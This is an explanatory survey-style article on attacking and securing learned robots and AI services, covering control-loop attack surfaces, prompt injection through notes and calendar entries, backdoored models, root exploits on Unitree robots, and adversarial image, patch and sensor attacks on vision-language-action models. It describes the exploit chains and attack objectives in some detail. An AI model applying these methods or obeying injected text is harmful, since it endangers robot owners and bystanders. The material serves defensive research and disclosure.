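# How learning-based robots and AI services are attacked and secured

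## What changes when a system's behaviour is learned?

The security of learning-based systems is the branch of computer security that deals with machines and online services whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. It covers robots controlled by a policy, which is a trained function that turns the robot's observations into actions. It also covers AI services, which offer a model over a network together with the storage, retrieval, tools and accounts around it. Both are vulnerable to stolen passwords and unprotected networks, as any software is, but training adds further weaknesses. For example, an attacker may be able to make a robot arm miss its target by sticking a printed pattern on a nearby object, without changing the robot's code.

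*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how robots gradually came to rely on learned behaviour. The industrial arms of the 1980s and 1990s repeated fixed trajectories under handwritten rules. Engineers then used learning for single parts of the robot, such as object recognition, but still designed the overall architecture by hand. Policies that map sensor readings directly to actions followed in the 2010s, and since about 2020 robots have begun to use large models trained on text and images to interpret people's requests and plan the work. At each step, more of the behaviour moved from code that a person can read into a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts.

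### One turn of the control loop

When someone asks a household robot to put a mug in the dishwasher, that request is the user task. Cameras and joint sensors supply an observation made up of images and the angle of each joint. From the observation, software builds a world state, a structured description of the surroundings (the mug is on the counter, the dishwasher is open, a glass stands between them). A planner divides the task into steps, and a policy turns the current step into an action, such as a new gripper position. Lower-level control converts the action into motor commands. The arm moves, the scene changes, and the loop starts again with a new observation.

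Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, write this loop as a chain:

(u, mₜ, oₜ) → sₜ → hₜ → pₜ → aₜ → rₜ₊₁ → xₜ₊₁

Here u is the task, m the history, memory and retrieved documents available at time t, o the observation, s the world state, h the model's internal reasoning, p the plan and a the action. The last two terms are r, the robot's own state after it has acted, and x, the state of the physical surroundings, from which the next observation comes. A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. There is one wherever a link passes its result to a part with more power over the machine. The system's attack surface is the set of points where an adversary can act on it or take data from it.

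Some of those points lie underneath the chain. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of security and privacy research on such robots, counts middleware among a robot's components. Middleware is the software, such as ROS 2, that carries messages between the robot's parts. The review also counts outside infrastructure: cloud services, remote memory, telemetry and suppliers.

Because the chain is a loop, errors can grow. If the robot slightly misjudges the mug's position, its arm reaches off course, which moves the camera on its wrist, and the next image comes from the wrong angle. Ma and colleagues argue that the modules rarely pass their uncertainty to one another, so the robot keeps moving quickly when it should slow down and look again. They add that the same movement can be harmless in one physical state and dangerous in another, so it is unsafe to approve an action once in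 advance and rely on that approval later.

### Three designs for the controller

A reinforcement-learned policy is trained by trial and error, usually in simulation. It tries actions, a program scores the results, and training shifts the weights towards actions that scored well. Engineers use such policies mainly for walking and balance. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) gives the example of NaVILA, a system for legged robots in which a larger model issues short movement commands in words and a reinforcement-learned policy moves the legs. A walking policy that takes in only joint readings and a commanded motion has no text input for an attacker to tamper with, but its sensors, commands and training can still be attacked.

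In another design, a language model, or a model that handles both text and images, makes a plan that conventional controllers carry out. Kadam and Parsa describe Mobility VLA, which needs no policy training despite its name. Someone films a tour of the building, the model finds the video frame that matches the request, and an ordinary graph-based controller drives the robot there. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a variant in which Google's Gemini 2.0 controls a robot by writing program code, again without further training on robot actions. Because the plan is text or code, a separate program can inspect it before the robot moves.

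A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a single model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. RT-2, which introduced the term in 2023, expressed robot actions as text tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. In the notation of Kadam and Parsa, a VLA is a policy π(Aₜ | oₜ). The observation oₜ contains the images, the instruction and usually the robot's joint state, and Aₜ is an action chunk, a list of the next H actions. Because the model outputs several actions at a time, the robot can act faster than the model runs. The model π₀, with 3.3 billion parameters, takes 73 milliseconds to compute a chunk on a desktop graphics card but can control a robot at up to 50 actions a second. The security drawback of a VLA is that, as Liu and colleagues note, the world state, the reasoning and the plan may never appear in a form that anyone outside the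 model can check.

Working systems combine these designs. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) uses a reasoning model as an orchestrator, which calls a VLA as a tool and sends it instructions in everyday language. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes this orchestrator as one of a growing number of reasoning models for robots. A sentence inserted into the orchestrator's input can therefore reach the robot's arm through the same channel as legitimate instructions.

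Running a model on a distant server also gives attackers a network link to target. *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026), a study of the computing loads that VLAs create, concludes that control deadlines tend to favour hardware on or near the robot, since a round trip to a remote server uses up some of the time available before each deadline. But Kadam and Parsa report a navigation system that tolerates delays of up to six seconds, with its large model on a remote workstation and a small adapter on the robot.

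### The parts of an AI service

An AI service also runs in a loop, with tool calls in place of movements. In the loop that *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes, the model receives a context (all the text currently in front of it) and emits a structured request that names an operation, such as sending an email, and its parameters. A separate layer of software executes the request and appends the result to the context, and the model then produces its next step. Because nobody fixes the order of calls beforehand, it depends on the context, which may include documents from strangers.

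The model is surrounded by components that later attacks exploit. Retrieval fetches documents that seem relevant to a request. Memory stores notes from one conversation for use in the next. Tools give the model access to mailboxes, files or payment systems. Accounts link each request to a person and set what the tools may access on that person's behalf, and logs keep copies of requests and answers for the operator. These systems are becoming more layered. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes services that read private data, call tools, keep memory and pass subtasks to specialised models, so that permission to act is passed along a chain of programs.

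Memory is a particular security concern. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of services that keep state over long periods, found that several attacks rely on the same weakness, a stored record that can influence an action even though no current permission covers that use. Only 72 of the 435 entries in the survey's corpus address permission.

### What an attacker wants and what an attacker can reach

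Security engineers divide what they protect into confidentiality, integrity and availability. *SPA* (2026), a paper on controlling the flow of information in language-model services, takes the first two from classical computer security. Confidentiality means that sensitive information reaches only people authorised to receive it; sending a bedroom image to a stranger violates it. Integrity means that untrustworthy information does not influence actions that require trustworthy inputs; a forged joint reading that steers an arm violates it. Availability means that the system works when someone needs it. Liu and colleagues cite FreezeVLA, an attack, tested in simulation, that uses altered images to make a VLA stop acting. The attack leaks no data and causes no violent movement, but it leaves the robot idle, perhaps when its owner needs it.

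For Liu and colleagues, security concerns deliberate adversaries, while safety also includes harm that nobody intended. If a robot overlooks a glass in poor light and breaks it, that is a safety failure. If someone placed a pattern on the counter to make the robot overlook the glass, it is also a security failure. The distinction matters in practice because chance errors seldom produce a system's worst case, whereas an attacker searches for it.

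How well that search can work depends on the attacker's access. With white-box access, the attacker can read the model's weights and calculate how each small change to an image would alter the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Liu and colleagues place grey-box access in between, for an attacker who knows the architecture or the list of robot skills. They also add system-level access, which covers middleware messages, credentials or cloud interfaces. Anyone can get white-box access to an open model such as OpenVLA by downloading it for free. A printed patch also requires physical access, because somebody must put it where the camera will see it.

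### Why learned behaviour is harder to secure

A learned system has no complete specification of which outputs are wrong. An engineer can check a conventional motor controller against a written description of what it should do, but nobody has such a description for "tidy the kitchen", because it would have to cover every kitchen. Developers rely on benchmarks instead, and these can mislead badly. Kadam and Parsa report that OpenVLA and π₀ both succeeded in more than 90% of trials on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, but fell to 0% on LIBERO-PRO, a test that moved the objects slightly from their training positions. The later π₀.₅ did better, at 38% on one group of tasks. In a related test, LIBERO-Plus, changing the camera viewpoint or starting pose cut success from about 95% to under 30%, and many of the models largely ignored the instruction. These failures occurred in simulation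 without an attacker, and an attacker could deliberately choose the conditions that a benchmark leaves out.

Learned systems are less fully specified than ordinary software, but the difference is a matter of degree, since few large programs have a full specification either. Parts of a robot's behaviour remain easy to specify, such as a speed limit, a maximum force or a zone the arm must not enter, but a specification does not capture the meaning of the task.

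Training data shapes behaviour in ways that are hard to trace afterwards. Experiments that removed parts of the training data for the robot model π₀.₅ showed that data from other robots and surroundings mattered for work in unfamiliar homes, while web data helped mainly with unfamiliar objects. If honest data has such specific effects, planted data can have them too. Liu and colleagues note that attackers who plant a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, preserve good performance on normal tasks, so a model can pass normal tests and still contain a backdoor. A developer who finds the fault cannot fix it by correcting a line of code, and has to retrain the model or limit its actions from outside.

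A language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and the text of a retrieved web page as one sequence of tokens. With a database, by contrast, a programmer can send a command and a customer's name separately, so that the name is never run as a command. Ma and colleagues trace prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction, to this lack of strict isolation between instructions and data. Training can make a model more likely to favour its developer's rules, but it does not guarantee this in the way that code can keep a database's commands separate from its data. Models that take camera images have the same problem, because an image can contain writing.

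### A home robot as the example

Later sections use the example of a hypothetical home robot with cameras, a microphone and an arm. A vision-language-action model (VLA) runs on the robot. The planner, a larger language model, runs in the manufacturer's cloud and can read the owner's calendar.

When the owner says "lay the table for tonight", the robot picks up the request through its microphone and sends it to the cloud. The planner checks the calendar for that evening, finds four guests, and sends back short instructions such as "put a plate at the left end of the table". The VLA combines each instruction with the current camera images and outputs a chunk of arm movements. The robot sends images and progress reports back to the planner, and the manufacturer keeps a log under the owner's account. The calendar is the easiest trust boundary to overlook, because the owner controls it but other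 people can write into it by sending invitations.

Products of this kind are close to the market. 1X (2026), a robotics company, announced in April that its Californian factory had started full-scale production of NEO, a humanoid for the home, with first customer shipments planned for 2026. The company says NEO performs its perception and reasoning on an on-board computer without heavy use of the cloud. Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech news report, describes wide-angle cameras in its head and control by voice or app. For tasks the robot cannot yet do, a 1X employee steers it remotely after the owner has scheduled a session and given the employee access. This remote access adds a trust boundary that the invented robot does not have.

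### Where an attack enters, how it spreads and what it causes

Names such as "backdoor" or "prompt injection" describe a technique but not where the attacker got in. The same injected sentence could come through the owner's account, a calendar entry or a note on the fridge, and each needs a different defence. Liu and colleagues therefore classify attacks by the first trust boundary that the attacker compromises. They list twelve of these entry points, which they call attack surfaces, and group them into five layers. The right-hand column below applies their scheme to the home robot.

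| Layer | Attack surface | What an attacker would alter first in the home robot |
|---|---|---|
| Development and supply chain | Model, data and supply chain | Training data, or a VLA file from a third party |
| External input | User instruction | A command given as the owner's request |
| External input | Context and memory | A calendar entry or a stored note that the planner retrieves |
| External input | Physical semantic environment | A written note that the camera reads correctly |
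| External input | Perception and sensors | The camera image itself, through a printed pattern or a light |
| External input | World state | The recorded position of the table, or a joint angle |
| Cognition and decision | Internal reasoning | The model's intermediate reasoning |
| Cognition and decision | Task planning | The order of steps in the plan |
| Cognition and decision | Action and tool interface | A calendar request, or a chunk of arm movements |
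| Infrastructure and collaboration | Middleware, network and external services | Messages inside the robot, or the link to the cloud |
| Infrastructure and collaboration | Multi-robot communication | A claim sent by a second robot, if there is one |
| Physical execution and availability | Execution control | Motor commands or the stop function |

In their notation, an attack is a tuple ⟨B₀, M, P, E⟩ of the entry boundary B₀, the mechanism M, the path P along which the effect spreads, and the final effect E. For example, a note on the fridge might tell the robot to put the plates on the floor. This attack enters through the physical semantic environment, its mechanism is prompt injection, it spreads through perception into the plan and then the arm's actions, and its final effect is broken plates. If the VLA instead carries a backdoor triggered by a certain red cup, the attack entered through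 the supply chain, months before the cup appeared on camera. Execution control counts as the entry boundary only when someone interferes directly with the motors, their trajectories or the stop function, not when an attack that entered elsewhere ends in violent movement.

Liu and colleagues concede that the scheme depends on judgement, especially for VLAs, in which perception, reasoning and action are hard to tell apart. Their counts of papers per surface measure how much attention researchers have paid to each surface, not how dangerous it is. But knowing the entry point helps to decide where a defence belongs. The camera read the note on the fridge correctly, so better vision would not have helped. The robot needs a rule that it may treat writing found in the room as information about the room, but not as orders. A printed pattern that distorts the image calls for more robust perception,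 because a rule about who may give orders would not catch it.

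## How do attackers take over a robot's ordinary software?

An attacker who controls a robot's onboard computer can control the robot without having to fool its model with a printed pattern or a note on the fridge. The model is one of many programs on that computer, and others bring it images and carry its actions to the motors. In the home robot, the attacker could replace the camera image before it reaches the VLA, rewrite the chunk of arm movements the VLA produces, or shut the VLA down and send motor commands directly. Training the VLA to resist deception would not help, because the attack does not depend on the VLA making a mistake.

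Full control usually means root, the administrator account on Linux and similar operating systems, which can read, change or run almost anything on the machine. The Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg) and costs about $20,000, has a computer called the Locomotion PC that runs its camera, speakers and motors. Olivier Laflamme, a security researcher, gained root on it in 2026. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes his list of what an attacker could then do: spy through the robot's cameras and microphones, replace or backdoor its image-recognition models, tamper with its movement logic, and switch off collision detection. Someone with root can therefore install a backdoor after the owner has unpacked the robot, without going through the supply chain.

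### How ROS 2 and DDS carry commands

ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2) is a set of libraries and conventions for dividing a robot's software into separate programs called nodes. One node might read the camera, another run the policy and another drive the joints. Nodes exchange most of their data through named channels called topics. The camera node publishes each image on a topic, and every node that subscribes to the topic receives a copy. A node can publish without identifying its subscribers, and a subscriber usually accepts a message regardless of which node sent it.

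The messages normally travel over DDS (Data Distribution Service), an industry standard for exchanging data between programs. A program that joins a DDS network announces itself and lists the topics it wants to read or write. DDS then connects it to every participant with a matching topic and data format. This lets an engineer add a new sensor without reconfiguring the rest of the robot. But by default DDS does not check the identity of new participants, so anyone who gets onto the network is trusted as part of the robot.

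A program that has joined the system without proving its identity can subscribe to the camera topic and watch the feed. It can also publish movement commands, and the joint controller can't distinguish a forged message from a genuine one if the name and format are right. It can flood a topic so that real commands arrive late. The attacker still needs access to the network and some knowledge of the robot's messages, and the genuine policy keeps publishing its own commands, which may conflict with the forged ones. ROS 2's security features, known as SROS2, give nodes identities and permissions, but developers have to turn them on.

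The problem is older than ROS 2. *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (2018) searched the public internet for robots running the original ROS, in which a central program called the master connects the nodes. With the owner's consent, the researchers took over one robot through its open master, reading its sensors and moving its actuators remotely. The scan also found two of their own machines, a Baxter robot and a drone, which they had not meant to put online. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10271* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, recorded that robots made by MiR exposed their whole graph of ROS nodes and topics on every network interface, including poorly secured wireless ones.

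Access to DDS can also let an attacker run their own code on the robot, as well as move it. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes work by Laflamme and a fellow researcher, Ruikai, on the Go2, Unitree's four-legged robot. The Go2 lets owners program their own sequences of movements. In firmware 1.1.7 (firmware is the software installed on the device itself), the component behind this feature accepted DDS messages without authentication and ran the Python code in them as root, so an attacker could install any software. In firmware 1.1.11, the two researchers also reached this component by tampering with ready-made movement blocks that the Android app kept on the owner's phone.

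According to the Polish news report *Edward Warchocki to idealny szpieg. Luka pokazuje, jakie ryzyko stwarzają chińskie roboty* (Spider's Web, 2026), Unitree reproduced both flaws and told the researchers that firmware 1.1.13 fixed them, although one might remain in the educational version of the Go2. The researchers could not test every version or model and did not claim that every Unitree robot was vulnerable to the same attack.

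### UniBLEed: a chain of missing checks

Laflamme then spent about three months on the G1 EDU, a separate model from the standard G1. He published the results on 27 August 2026 as UniBLEed. The name plays on BLE (Bluetooth Low Energy), the short-range radio link that phones use to set up many devices. He described two ways to gain root access on the Locomotion PC, one from the robot's network and one from within Bluetooth range.

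The network route combines three weaknesses, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), an entry in the flaw catalogue of Spain's national cybersecurity agency. A bridge between outside connections and the robot's internal DDS messages required no login. Any program on the robot could read a file that held a fixed encryption key. And the robot's chatbot service, which accepts documents as background knowledge, did not restrict where it saved them, so an attacker could upload a file into a folder whose scripts another service ran as root. By Paganini's count, the attack took five DDS messages. The chatbot service's flaw was in the ordinary code that handled file names, not in the language model, and this kind of mistake was around long before chatbots.

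The Bluetooth route is longer. A new G1 has no Wi-Fi connection, so the owner's phone has to send it the network name and password over Bluetooth. Unitree designed this process to stop strangers from doing the same. The robot encrypted its secret key before sending it to the app, and only Unitree's cloud could decrypt it. The app forwarded the encrypted key to the cloud, got the decrypted key back, and used it to prove to the robot that it had permission to change the settings. Laflamme agrees that this is safe in theory, but it depended on the cloud decrypting the key only for the robot's owner.

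| Part of the system | Missing check | What the attacker gained | What the attacker still lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth setup | The robot answered a first request from a device that had not paired with it | The robot's key, in encrypted form | A way to decrypt it |
| Cloud account | The cloud did not check that the account belonged to the robot's owner | The readable key, and so access to the Wi-Fi settings | Control of the robot's programs |
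| Wi-Fi setup script | The script copied a password into a configuration file without neutralising special characters | A robot that joined the attacker's own Wi-Fi network | Root |
| Bluetooth server | The program did not check the length of incoming data | A way to overwrite memory and run a command as root | The program's location in memory |

The final gap in the table is deliberate. Operating systems load programs at random memory addresses so that an attacker who can overwrite memory does not know which address to target. Laflamme used the chatbot flaw only to find where the Bluetooth server was in memory. That flaw also gives root by itself to someone already on the robot's network, so The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) treats the two routes as independent, even though the Bluetooth demonstration used both flaws.

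The official severity scores, which run from 0 to 10, reflect that dependence on several flaws. The network route scores 8.7, while INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) gives the Bluetooth route 7.7. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack*, an advisory from a vulnerability-tracking company, rates the complexity of the Bluetooth attack as high. Because the attack needs every flaw, a defender can stop it by fixing any one of them. But a reviewer who saw only the unpaired Bluetooth request might well have called it harmless, since it gave away only an encrypted key.

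Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), a Russian news report, says that Laflamme reproduced the two flaws on four robots and that they affected firmware versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2. A compromised G1 can use its own Bluetooth radio to attack another G1 within range, as a computer worm spreads between machines. Laflamme tested this with two robots in one room. The test showed that one robot can infect another, but it is little evidence of how the attack would spread in a warehouse with dozens of them, where distance, walls and differing firmware could interrupt it. Nobody has confirmed whether other Unitree models share the flaws.

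Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud in July 2026, before Laflamme published. The check stops strangers from fetching new keys. According to The Hacker News, an attacker now needs either an account tied to the target robot or key material obtained earlier, which the check does not revoke.

At the end of August, The Hacker News could not confirm which firmware version, if any, contained the repairs. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), a December news round-up, reports Laflamme as saying that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the attack chain, though he had not checked the fix himself. The round-up also describes a related cloud mistake at Shark, where a certificate taken from one robot vacuum could be used to command other people's vacuums.

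### UniPwn: one secret for several models

Unitree's Bluetooth setup had failed in a simpler way a year earlier. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes UniPwn, which researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed on 20 September 2025. It affected the Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and the G1 and H1 humanoids. These robots encrypted their Bluetooth setup messages with keys that were hard-coded into the firmware and shared between robots. Makris had published the keys that July, and from then on anyone could pass as an authorised user by encrypting one fixed word with them.

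The robot then accepted a Wi-Fi name and password from that sender and placed the text inside a system command without checking it. NIST's *CVE 2025 35027* (2025), an entry in the US government's flaw catalogue, confirms that suitably chosen text would run as root when the robot restarted its Wi-Fi service. This resembles prompt injection, but programmers can reliably prevent it as they do with database queries, by passing the password separately from the command.

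UniPwn also relied on more than one flaw, but it needed neither a cloud account nor a program's location in memory. The same published keys let an attacker into four product lines. By the time of UniBLEed, security had improved because an attacker had to obtain a separate key for each G1, but the service that released the keys had a faulty ownership check. Part of the repair was also easier, because Unitree could correct that check once, on its own servers, and immediately protect every G1 from new key requests. Hard-coded keys, by contrast, stay in each robot until its owner installs new firmware.

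Makris and Finisterre also said infected robots could find and attack others nearby, though their published demonstration only rebooted a robot. Laflamme's test with two robots went further. Makris and Finisterre first contacted the manufacturer, Unitree, in May 2025 and said it stopped replying in July. On 29 September, the company announced it had completed most of the fixes. Laflamme, by contrast, praised Unitree's security team, and the company paid him for his findings.

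Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, had separately reported that Unitree robots send undisclosed telemetry. He advised owners to keep the robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and disable Bluetooth. Disabling Bluetooth apparently took more than changing a setting. IEEE Spectrum quotes him as saying, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real."

### Robots that trust their local network

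Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a rugged four-legged robot made by Ghost Robotics. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports on an INCIBE advisory about three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's controller app, found by Víctor Manuel Charro García, Adrián Campazas Vega and Claudia Álvarez Aparicio. The advisory recorded no solution. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without logging in, then watch the cameras, steer the robot, change its sensors or trigger the emergency stop. A modified copy of the app could join a live session without the operator noticing. An attacker who intercepted traffic on the local network could cut the operator off and prevent them from regaining control.

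An emergency stop command from a stranger is a nuisance in an empty yard but could be serious during a security patrol. If an attacker has cut off the operator, the operator's own stop command may also fail to reach the robot. A login on the administration page would deal with the first problem. The second also requires the robot to verify who sent each command and to do something safe when it loses contact with its operator.

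Industrial robots have similar weaknesses. TechRadar's *Vulnerable robot controllers could threaten worker safety* describes a 2026 flaw in PolyScope 5, the operating system for Universal Robots' collaborative arms, which work alongside people. A server on the robot passed text from the network to the underlying operating system without neutralising commands hidden in it. The attacker needed no login, and the flaw received a severity score of 9.8. The attack worked only if the server was switched on and reachable, and Universal Robots says its products are not meant to face the internet directly. But an infected office computer on the same factory network could reach the robot unless the two were separated. Version 5.25.1 fixes the flaw.

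In each of these cases, the designers relied on the local network to keep strangers out. That was easier to justify when a robot stood in a cage and its network cable ended in the same room. The local network gives the G1 little protection, because an attacker can use Bluetooth to make the robot join a different network.

### What the flaw database counts

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched an open database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November. Of 1,134 assessed records, 897 (79.1%) describe flaws that attackers can exploit over a network or from nearby, for example by Bluetooth. Only 8 describe flaws that require touching the hardware.

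Only 255 of the records are specific to robots. Of these, 167 (65.5%) describe flaws that an attacker can use over a network with no login and no action by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software. It also judged that 81 (31.8%) could seriously affect physical safety, but it presents this as its own analysis, not a count of proven attacks.

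Some of the other half of the flaws may also have been fixed, because the figure counts only repairs the group could confirm. The G1's manufacturer, for example, released new firmware, but the person who found the flaw has not tested it. Robot makers may also publish less about their repairs than AI software projects do. This uncertainty leaves owners with no way to know which version is safe to run.

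VicOne, a security company that helped build the database, also offers to help robot makers and operators assess their security risks, so it benefits commercially if the problem looks serious. That matters more for the judgement about physical safety than for the count of records. VicOne says in a press release that it tracked more than 20 public incidents and disclosures over 18 months, but that total includes published research as well as attacks, so it isn't a count of attacks either.

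A flaw enters such a database when somebody finds and publishes it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. When the Universal Robots flaw became public, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had received no reports of its exploitation, despite the score of 9.8. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable, and Laflamme and Ruikai bought their Go2 with their own money. A manufacturer that sells only to a few large customers could therefore have no recorded flaws simply because no outsider has been able to examine its machines. The Robotic Hacking Community writes on its profile at CTFtime, a site that lists hacking contests, that security researchers have only begun to explore these machines. The number of records will probably rise as more researchers examine robots, even if attackers lose interest.

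Adding up catalogue entries also doesn't give a consistent count of programming mistakes, because one entry can cover several. The entry for the G1's network route combines three weaknesses under one number, whereas the Vision 60's three flaws each have their own number.

The opposite error is also possible, because attacks can happen without leaving a public record. Makris warned that an intruder could hide a program in a Unitree robot's startup routine that sends out data and blocks new firmware without the owner's knowledge, leaving the owner with nothing to report. Measuring how often robots are attacked would require incident reports from their operators, and counts of how many robots are in use and how many an outsider can reach. The 2018 internet scan addressed only the last of these, and only for machines running the original ROS.

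## How can a learned controller be misled by what it observes?

An attacker can influence a robot's actions through its sensors without breaking into its software, because the policy relies on sensor data. Of the 58 attack records that Liu and colleagues collected up to August 2026, 29 involve perception. Only the interface for actions and tools is involved in as many.

The technique comes from work on image classifiers, models that assign a label to a picture. An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model gives an output the attacker wants. For an image x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for a small change δ that makes the classifier F as wrong as possible:

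maximise L(F(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The loss L measures the error, and ε caps how much any pixel value may change. An attacker with white-box access repeatedly nudges each pixel in the direction that raises the loss. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2017 attack of this kind that altered selected regions of an image to fool the object classifier of iCub, a humanoid research robot.

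### From one wrong label to a wrong trajectory

A classifier gives one answer and the attack is over. A robot's policy gives a new answer at every turn of the control loop, and each answer affects the next image. The attacker therefore chooses a series of changes δ₀, δ₁, … and tries to maximise a score c added up over the whole trajectory:

maximise Σₜ c(xₜ, aₜ), subject to ‖δₜ‖∞ ≤ ε at every step,

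where aₜ = π(oₜ + δₜ) and xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, aₜ)

The policy π, observation o, action a and surroundings x are the same as in the control loop described earlier, and f is the physics that takes the surroundings from one state to the next. The score might be the distance between a mug and the dishwasher, or the force with which the arm hits the counter.

Because a robot's controller observes and acts in a repeated loop, an attacker has more chances to mislead it. A change to the input that has no effect while the arm crosses an empty counter may have a large one when the gripper is above a glass, and early errors can lead to later ones. But the loop can also make attacks harder, because the camera view changes as the arm moves, and an input change calculated for an earlier view may no longer work.

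Whether a small error grows depends on the controller as well as the attack. Suppose one altered image puts the gripper 1 mm off course, and every later step multiplies the deviation by 1.2. After 20 steps the gripper is about 38 mm off (1.2²⁰), enough to miss the handle of a mug. If the controller instead corrects a fifth of the deviation at each step, about 0.01 mm remains. If the attacker adds another 1 mm at every step, the gripper ends up about 187 mm off course with the first controller, while with the second the deviation levels off at just under 5 mm. Real deviations don't grow at a fixed rate, since the arm soon hits the table or the end of its reach. Still, the size of the change to the pixels is clearly a poor guide to the damage, and Liu and colleagues recommend measuring deviation from the path, collisions and the final state of the room instead.

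### Altered pixels

To alter individual pixels, an attacker has to get between the camera and the model. Li and colleagues describe a threat model in which a device intercepts the camera's data before the operating system processes it. An attacker with root access to the robot could also alter pixels, but would have no need to. Pixel attacks are therefore mostly useful for measuring how fragile a model is when the attacker has every advantage.

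Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FreezeVLA*, set out how the freezing attack mentioned earlier works. The VLAs they tested can output a token that ends the sequence of actions or means "do nothing". The attacker knows the model's weights and adjusts the image to make that token more likely, but does not know what the user will ask for. The method therefore alternates between two searches. The first takes 20 possible instructions and swaps influential words for synonyms that make freezing less likely. The second adjusts the image until the model freezes despite the reworded instructions:

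minimise over δ [ maximise over instructions p: L(π(o + δ, p), stop) ], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255

Under this bound, no pixel value changes by more than 4 of its 255 levels. On images from LIBERO, the simulated benchmark, the attack froze OpenVLA in 95.4% of cases, SpatialVLA in 73.3% and π₀ in 59.8%. Random noise of the same strength froze OpenVLA in 8.3% of cases and never froze the other two. For OpenVLA, most of the gain came from preparing the image against many instructions, which raised the attack's success rate from 17.0% to 92.0% before any synonym search. For π₀, the synonym search mattered more, raising the rate from 25.4% to 54.2%.

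A frozen robot keeps its camera still, so the altered image continues to fit the view. An attack that makes the arm swing often fails because it moves the camera. A motionless robot can also look as though it has finished its work or is on standby, so its owner may not notice for some time. But these results cover only white-box access and simulated scenes. They also depend on how much the attacker may change the image. The attack almost never froze SpatialVLA when the limit was 1 level instead of 4, but nearly always did when it was 8.

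### Printed patches

An attacker who uses a printed patch can change only a small region of the camera image, but can put any pattern there. The attacker designs the patch on a computer by pasting it into many recorded scenes and adjusting it until it causes errors in all of them. One common method, UADA, maximises the average squared distance ‖a − a′‖² between the correct action a and the action a′ that the vision-language-action (VLA) model outputs when the patch is in view.

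In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Xu and Li (2026) examined patches that carry over from one task to another. Their attacker downloads a public VLA and designs a patch on one group of tasks. The target is a version of the same VLA that someone else has fine-tuned (trained further) for different tasks. The attacker has neither its new weights nor its data. In simulation, OpenVLA attempted 100 episodes in each of four groups of tasks. Without a patch, it succeeded in 53% to 78% of episodes, depending on the group. With any of seven patches, all designed on a single group, it succeeded in at most 10% of episodes in every group. A real WidowX arm running OpenVLA, told to put a yellow duck in a blue bowl, succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and 5 of 20 with one.

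The researchers traced part of this transfer to how the model represents the robot itself. UADA's objective concerns only actions, yet its patch produced internal features resembling a robot arm where the patch lay, as if the scene contained a second arm. Another method, VLA-Hijack, weakens the features of the real arm. Every manipulation task depends on knowing where the arm is, so a patch that corrupts this information can work without being designed for the task. Even adding an ordinary image of a second arm to the scene cut OpenVLA's success rate to between 1% and 7%.

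A manufacturer therefore can't rely on private fine-tuning data to protect a model built from a public one. If the home robot's VLA started as a public download, an adversarial patch designed on that download might work on the robot too.

### Interference with the sensor

Some attacks disturb the camera's electronics or optics without changing the scene. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six such attacks on four VLAs, first in LIBERO and then on a real Franka Panda arm with two cameras. The attacker has only black-box access and does not need to know which model the robot runs.

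The attacks exploit different parts of a camera. A strong laser saturates the light sensor, and a flickering one produces coloured stripes across the image because many cameras read a picture line by line. Electromagnetic interference can disrupt the link between camera and computer, so that lines go missing and colours shift, or pieces of different frames are joined together. Ultrasound can shake the motion sensor in a stabilised camera, which then compensates for movement that never happened and blurs the picture. A projector adds a false image to the scene or the lens.

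OpenVLA did badly throughout. Strong laser light or blur brought it to 0% on every group of simulated tasks. The two π₀ models, which take images from several cameras, seemed much tougher in simulation, but not on the real arm:

| Attack | π₀, simulated (strong attack) | π₀, real arm | π₀-fast, simulated (strong attack) | π₀-fast, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85–99% | 10/10 | 60–97% | 10/10 |
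| Laser blinding | 24–78% | 0/10 | 36–85% | 0/10 |
| Projected image | 77–98% | 1/10 | 59–98% | 0/10 |
| Electromagnetic colour stripes | 81–99% | 6/10 | 54–99% | 0/10 |
| Electromagnetic frame splicing | 45–95% | 0/10 | 48–95% | 0/10 |
| Laser colour stripes | 40–96% | 3/10 | 51–94% | 0/10 |
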